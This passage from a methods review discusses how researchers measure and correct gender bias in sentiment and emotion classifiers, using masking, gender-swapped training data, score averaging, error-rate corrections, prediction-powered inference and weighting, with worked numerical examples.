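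Masking replaces the words that reveal a person's gender before the tool scores a text. "Mary said her boss was furious" might become "E1 said their boss was furious". If the tool uses a word list, an even simpler option is to delete entries such as "mother" and "father". Masking makes a tool give both sentences of a gender-swapped pair the same score, provided the software finds every gendered word. The software can easily miss indirect clues such as "pregnant" or "beard", and a classifier may also handle "E1" badly if its training data contained no such placeholders.

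Developers can balance the texts they train a model on instead of masking the texts they want to score. They add a copy of each labelled training text with the genders reversed and the label unchanged. In the film reviews that Bhaskaran and Bhallamudi used, sentences with a female noun had a higher average label than those with a male noun. If no sentence has both kinds of noun, adding the reversed copies gives both groups the same average label, 0.557.

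Adding gender-swapped copies of sentences doubles the training data, and swapping words without regard to context can produce nonsense such as "he gave birth", as the review *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) points out. To swap first names, *It's All in the Name* (2019) pairs the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender in US records, taking into account how strongly each name leans towards one gender. Otherwise a program might replace Taylor with John when Taylor is already a man, leaving the gender unchanged. *Counter-GAP* (2023) found that swapping names reduced gender bias more than using placeholders did, but it tested this on working out whom a pronoun refers to, not on sentiment analysis.

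Jentzsch and Turan (2023), in *Gender Bias in BERT*, tested whether sentiment classifiers become less biased when gendered words are removed from the training data or when copies with those words swapped are added. They trained seven BERT-type models on 25,000 film reviews, on the same reviews without gendered words, and on the reviews plus their swapped copies (50,000 texts in all). They did this with each of three lists of gendered words, ranging from 5 pairs of pronouns to 341 pairs of words of all kinds, which produced 63 classifiers. Each classifier then scored a female and a male version of every test review. They report a significant bias in 57 of the 63 classifiers, 41 of which favoured the male versions, and conclude that neither treatment made a considerable difference.

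That conclusion seems too pessimistic about the copies when the aim is to compare groups. The table shows results for one model, RoBERTa base, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranges cover the three word lists.

| Training reviews | Average size of the change when gender is swapped | Net advantage of one gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0024 to 0.0036 | 0.0016 to 0.0020 |
| Gendered words removed | 0.0024 to 0.0038 | 0.0007 to 0.0010 |
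| Swapped copies | 0.0021 to 0.0027 | 0.0002 or less |

Swapping the gender in a review still changed its score by nearly as much as before, but the changes almost cancelled out across reviews when the classifier had trained on gender-swapped copies. Across all seven models, the net advantage for one gender averaged 0.0022 after gendered words were removed from the training data and 0.0011 after swapped copies were added. Every classifier that Jentzsch and Turan list as unbiased had trained on such copies, though the larger training set could explain part of the improvement. The biases are so small that they would hardly affect a study of groups.

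The size of the changes depended more on the choice of pretrained model than on whether the training data had been cleaned. The changes were about twice as large in ALBERT models as in BERT and RoBERTa, and about half as large in DistilBERT. Jentzsch and Turan therefore trace most of the bias to pretraining. A researcher may gain more by testing several models than by cleaning the training data of one.

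Reducing bias doesn't have to make a classifier less accurate. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) found no significant loss of accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences, although its test could have missed a small loss. But retraining can have other side effects. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, the retrained model gave far more emotion labels per caption than before.

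### Averaging the scores of swapped versions

Users of a commercial tool usually can't retrain it. Yeganegi, Hassani and Komendantova (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Bias in Social Media Sentiment Analysis*, propose adjusting its scores instead. A program finds the gendered words in a text, writes one version with the opposite gender and one with neutral words, and has the tool score all three:

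adjusted score = (original + gender-swapped + neutral) / 3

They also define a bias index, which is the distance between the original and neutral scores plus the distance between the swapped and neutral scores. The table shows some results from SentimentR, a lexicon-based tool, for sentences of the form "My daughter is in an earthquake".

| Words | Female | Male | Neutral | Adjusted | Bias index |
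|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| daughter / son / child | 0.04 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.24 |
| wife / husband / spouse | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.49 |
| girlfriend / boyfriend / partner | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.65 |
| mother / father / parent | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The method works as intended in the first row, where sentences about daughters and sons now get the same score. In the second and third rows, the tool already scored women and men identically, yet these rows have the highest bias index. The index is high because "spouse" and "partner" score differently from the gendered words, and the adjustment needlessly moves the female and male scores towards those of the neutral words. Averaging only the female and male versions would avoid this, and would remove the need for neutral words such as "pibling" (an aunt or uncle), which are probably rare in most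 tools' training data.

Yeganegi and colleagues allow unequal weights if a researcher has reason to trust one version more. But the scores for women and men are sure to match only if the original and swapped versions have equal weights. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the daughter's sentence would score −0.01 and the son's −0.10.

Yeganegi and colleagues applied the method to 10,053 posts written or shared on X (formerly Twitter) on the morning after the 2023 earthquake in Morocco, using GPT-3.5 to supply the replacement words. All five tools showed little gender bias, although their sentiment results differed widely. VADER had the lowest index of the three tools that report a figure for each sentiment class, but it classified every post as neutral. Its three figures are the proportions of the text that are positive, neutral and negative, but Yeganegi and colleagues treat them as probabilities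 and choose the largest, which is neutral in most ordinary sentences.

Only 137 of the posts, or 1.4 percent, contained gendered words. Even if the adjustment changed each of their scores by 0.1 in the same direction, the average for the whole dataset would move by just 0.0014. To make the adjustment, the researcher has to produce and score two extra versions of each affected post. Checking only suspicious cases takes less work. *BiasRV* (2021) presents a tool that looks for biased predictions while a classifier is in use. The tool's two-step shortcut saved 74 percent of the extra work but missed 6.7 percent of the biased predictions.

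### Why masking can't recover men's missed emotions

Masking, swapping and averaging all change words about gender. If a man writes "Haven't slept since Friday", they have nothing to change, so a tool that missed his distress will still miss it. The tools that Smirnov and colleagues tested on TalkLife were never given the writer's gender, and they still made more errors on men's posts. Yeganegi and colleagues also say that their index doesn't capture differences in how women and men choose their words.

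Adversarial training is a more direct attempt to equalise detection. While a classifier learns to recognise emotions, a second model learns to predict gender from the classifier's internal numbers, and the classifier is trained to make that prediction harder. *Examining and mitigating gender bias in text emotion detection task* (Odbal, Zhang and Ananiadou, 2022) reports a reduction of about 0.02 to 0.03 in a measure based on detection rates, presumably the gap between the genders, with performance falling by less than one point. If a tool detects 60 percent of women's sad posts and 55 percent of men's, a reduction of that size would close about half the gap. But the gap would also shrink if the classifier got worse on women's texts, so both rates need checking.

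The opposite approach is to give the tool the writer's gender. Smirnov and colleagues suggest that the gap they found is a lower bound because their tools didn't have this information, but the information could also help. *Exploring Demographic Language Variations to Improve Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media* (Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky, 2013) reports that women and men tend to use some words with different sentiment. For example, women were more likely to use "weakness" positively ("Chocolate is my weakness!"), while men were more likely to use it negatively.

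To find such words, Volkova and colleagues took 400,000 tweets by women and 400,000 by men in each of three languages. For each gender, they counted how often each word appeared alongside known positive and known negative words. They then gave their classifiers separate counts based on women's and men's usage. The table shows how often one type of classifier correctly sorted tweets into positive and negative. As a control, they also assigned the gendered words to women and men at random.

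| Language | Same word counts for everyone | Gender-specific counts | Randomly assigned counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71% | 73% | 70% |
| Spanish | 71% | 71% | 68% |
| Russian | 62% | 64% | 63% |

The gains are small, and another classifier's gain in English was only about three of the 943 test tweets. Giving the classifier the writer's gender without the separate counts brought no significant improvement. Thelwall's results on hotel reviews did not justify building separate versions either. Newer classifiers use the whole sentence and can often identify from "chocolate" which kind of weakness the writer means, so separate word counts are now mostly of historical interest.

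A gender-specific tool also can only be used if every writer's gender is known. Like separate word ratings for women and men, it can give identical texts different scores, which makes it unsuitable for comparing the two groups.

### Correcting shares with known error rates

If the tool's errors can't be removed, a researcher can measure them and allow for them. Suppose readers label a sample of posts by women and another by men. The detection rate is the share of sad posts that the tool labels sad, and the false-positive rate is the share of other posts that it wrongly labels sad. Together they determine the share the tool will measure:

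measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In the next table, readers have labelled 500 random posts by each gender and found 100 sad ones in each sample.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sad posts that the tool labels sad | 60 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
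| Other posts that the tool labels sad | 20 of 400 | 20 of 400 |
| Tool's share of sad posts in the full dataset | 16% | 15% |
| Corrected share | (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 20% | (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.55 − 0.05) = 20% |

The apparent gap disappears. Using one pair of error rates for everyone would have enlarged it, because the formula would divide both shares by the same number, which is less than one.

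The method's weakness is its uncertainty, since the rates come from only 100 sad posts per gender. If the readers' labels are correct, the corrected gap between women and men has a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The readers' counts alone, 100 sad posts out of 500 in each group, would give a margin of about 5 points. Small samples can also produce impossible results. If the tool labels 4 percent of posts sad and its false-positive rate is 5 percent, the formula gives a negative share of sad posts.

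The formula is more useful when the same error rates apply to several periods. In the earlier example with these rates, sadness rises from 10 to 15 percent of posts in both groups, but the tool measures a rise of only 2.75 points for women and 2.5 for men. The formula recovers the true shares at both times, so it corrects the scale difference that remains after subtracting a baseline. This works only if the error rates stay the same during the event, and they may change when, for example, annoyed men become furious.

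### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference uses the readers' labels more efficiently. It starts with the tool's result for all the posts and adds the average error in the labelled sample:

estimated share = tool's share in all posts + (readers' share − tool's share) in the labelled posts

Suppose that by chance the 500 labelled posts by women include 110 sad ones instead of 100. Readers then label 22 percent of the sample sad, while the true share in the full dataset is 20 percent. But the tool also labels a larger share of this sample sad than of the full dataset, say 17.2 percent instead of 16, which suggests that the sample is unusually sad. The corrected estimate is 16 + (22 − 17.2), or 20.8 percent, which is closer to the true share.

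The method also works for average valence, with scores in place of shares. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the name, makes no assumptions about how the tool works or how accurate it is. A biased tool doesn't shift the result on average, because the second term subtracts whatever bias the tool adds to the first. Survey statisticians have long used the same idea under the name "difference estimator". The original paper acknowledges this link, and *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) states it in its title.

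A poor tool can still add noise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the estimate that multiplies both the tool's shares by a number λ. With λ at 0 the estimate doesn't use the tool, and with λ at 1 it is the formula above. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and a well-chosen λ makes it at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. In the example with 500 labelled posts per gender, the best value is about 0.65 for women and 0.63 for men.

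| Method | Error from the tool's bias | 95% margin for the gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's shares, uncorrected | 1 point | close to 0 in a very large dataset |
| Error-rate formula | none | ±7.0 points |
| Readers' labels alone | none | ±5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | none | ±4.3 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | none | ±4.0 points |

In this example, the uncorrected gap is off by 1 point, which is less than the margin of any corrected estimate. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 8,000 labelled posts per gender. So a correction based on a few hundred labels can reveal a large bias, but not whether a gap of a point or two is real. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning such a study.

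A study of change over time needs labelled posts from each period. If all of them come from the baseline, the correction adds the same amount to both periods and cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. If women's sadness rose from 10 to 15 percent, the corrected estimate of the increase would still be the tool's 2.75 points instead of the actual 5.

Design-based supervised learning applies a similar correction to each post, so that researchers can use the results in a regression. The researcher decides in advance how likely each post is to go to a human reader. A post that no reader labels keeps the tool's value. For the others,

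corrected value = tool's value + (reader's value − tool's value) / probability of selection

If readers label 1 post in 100, and the tool calls one of those posts "not sad" (0) when it is sad (1), the post's corrected value is 0 + 1 / 0.01, or 100. That value makes no sense for a single post, but the post stands in for about 100 similar posts that nobody read, and the average comes out right. A regression on these values can include gender, period and other factors such as age. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) tested the method on 18 text-classification tasks with labels from language models. The method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. It requires all the texts at the start, so it can't be used when posts are labelled as they arrive.

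*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) adds survey weights, which matter if the people who post differ from the population being studied. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds guarantees such as privacy, which could be useful for studying posts about mental health.

### When the human labels share the bias

All of these corrections adjust the tool's results towards the human labels, so biased labels produce biased corrected results. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* lists this among its limitations.

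In the earlier example, readers recognise 80 percent of women's sad posts and only 60 percent of men's. If 20 percent of each gender's posts are sad, the readers will label 16 percent of women's posts and 12 percent of men's as sad. Prediction-powered inference will reproduce that false gap of 4 percentage points, and more such labels will only narrow the margin of error around it.

Readers' actual bias is probably smaller. At the error rates in Troiano and colleagues' experiment, readers would measure 20 percent sadness as 15.3 percent for women and 14.4 percent for men, a false gap of nearly 1 point. The uncorrected tool in the earlier example had a false gap of 1 point, so thousands of hand labels would have barely reduced it.

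The best remedy is to ask some of the writers what they felt. Their answers can replace the readers' labels in any of the formulas above. But writers who agree to answer may not be typical, and a researcher working with old or anonymous posts usually can't ask. Hiding the writer's name from readers is easier and prevents them from guessing by stereotype, but it doesn't help them recognise an emotion that the text barely expresses.

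### Holding the mix of women and men fixed

When a study tracks a whole population over time, weighting can remove false changes that come from a changing mix of women and men. Each post gets a weight:

weight = chosen share of the writer's gender / actual share of that gender in the period

In the earlier case, women's share of the posts rises from 40 to 60 percent and nobody's mood changes, but the tool's measured share of sad posts rises from 13.8 to 15.2 percent. Holding the mix at half women and half men gives a measured share of 14.5 percent both times. This removes the false rise without anyone having to label posts, but the measured share is still far too low.

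Weighting requires each writer's gender, and wrong guesses weaken the correction more than one might expect. If 10 percent of women and 10 percent of men are misclassified, women's real share of the weighted posts still rises from 46 to 54 percent, so more than a third of the original change remains. Weighting also doesn't correct a direct comparison between women and men, because each group's average stays as biased as it was.

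### Repeating the analysis with another lexicon

Czarnek and Stillwell recommend using at least two lexicons built in different ways. In their study of age, positive emotion measured with LIWC fell after 50, which would have counted against the theory that older people focus more on their well-being. When measured with the NRC Emotion Lexicon, it continued to rise, which would have supported the theory.

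Czarnek and Stillwell traced the difference between the two tools by sorting the vocabulary into 50 topics. Four of the topics linked to age were political, and older people used all four more. The NRC list counts many political words as positive, including "president", "vote" and "democracy", but people on Twitter often use such words to complain. For example, the word that most often accompanied "credibility" was "lost". When they removed 187 political words from the positive list and 22 from the negative one, the two tools gave similar results for positive emotion.

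This agreement is partly a result of the method, because they chose the words to remove by checking which ones conflicted with the LIWC scores. Removing those words shows where the disagreement came from, but not that LIWC was right about old age. They also write that if two lexicons lead to the same conclusion, "the research evidence is reliable". That is too strong for comparisons of women and men, because all nine tools in the main analysis by Smirnov and colleagues made more valence errors on men's posts, so two of them could easily show the same false difference.

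A useful check is to look at which words produce a result in each group. If "love" makes up 4 of every 1,000 words that women write and 2 of every 1,000 that men write, it adds 0.2 percentage points to the gap in positive words. The researcher can then read a few dozen posts by each gender that contain the word, and count how many express affection and how many say something like "I'd love to know who approved this".
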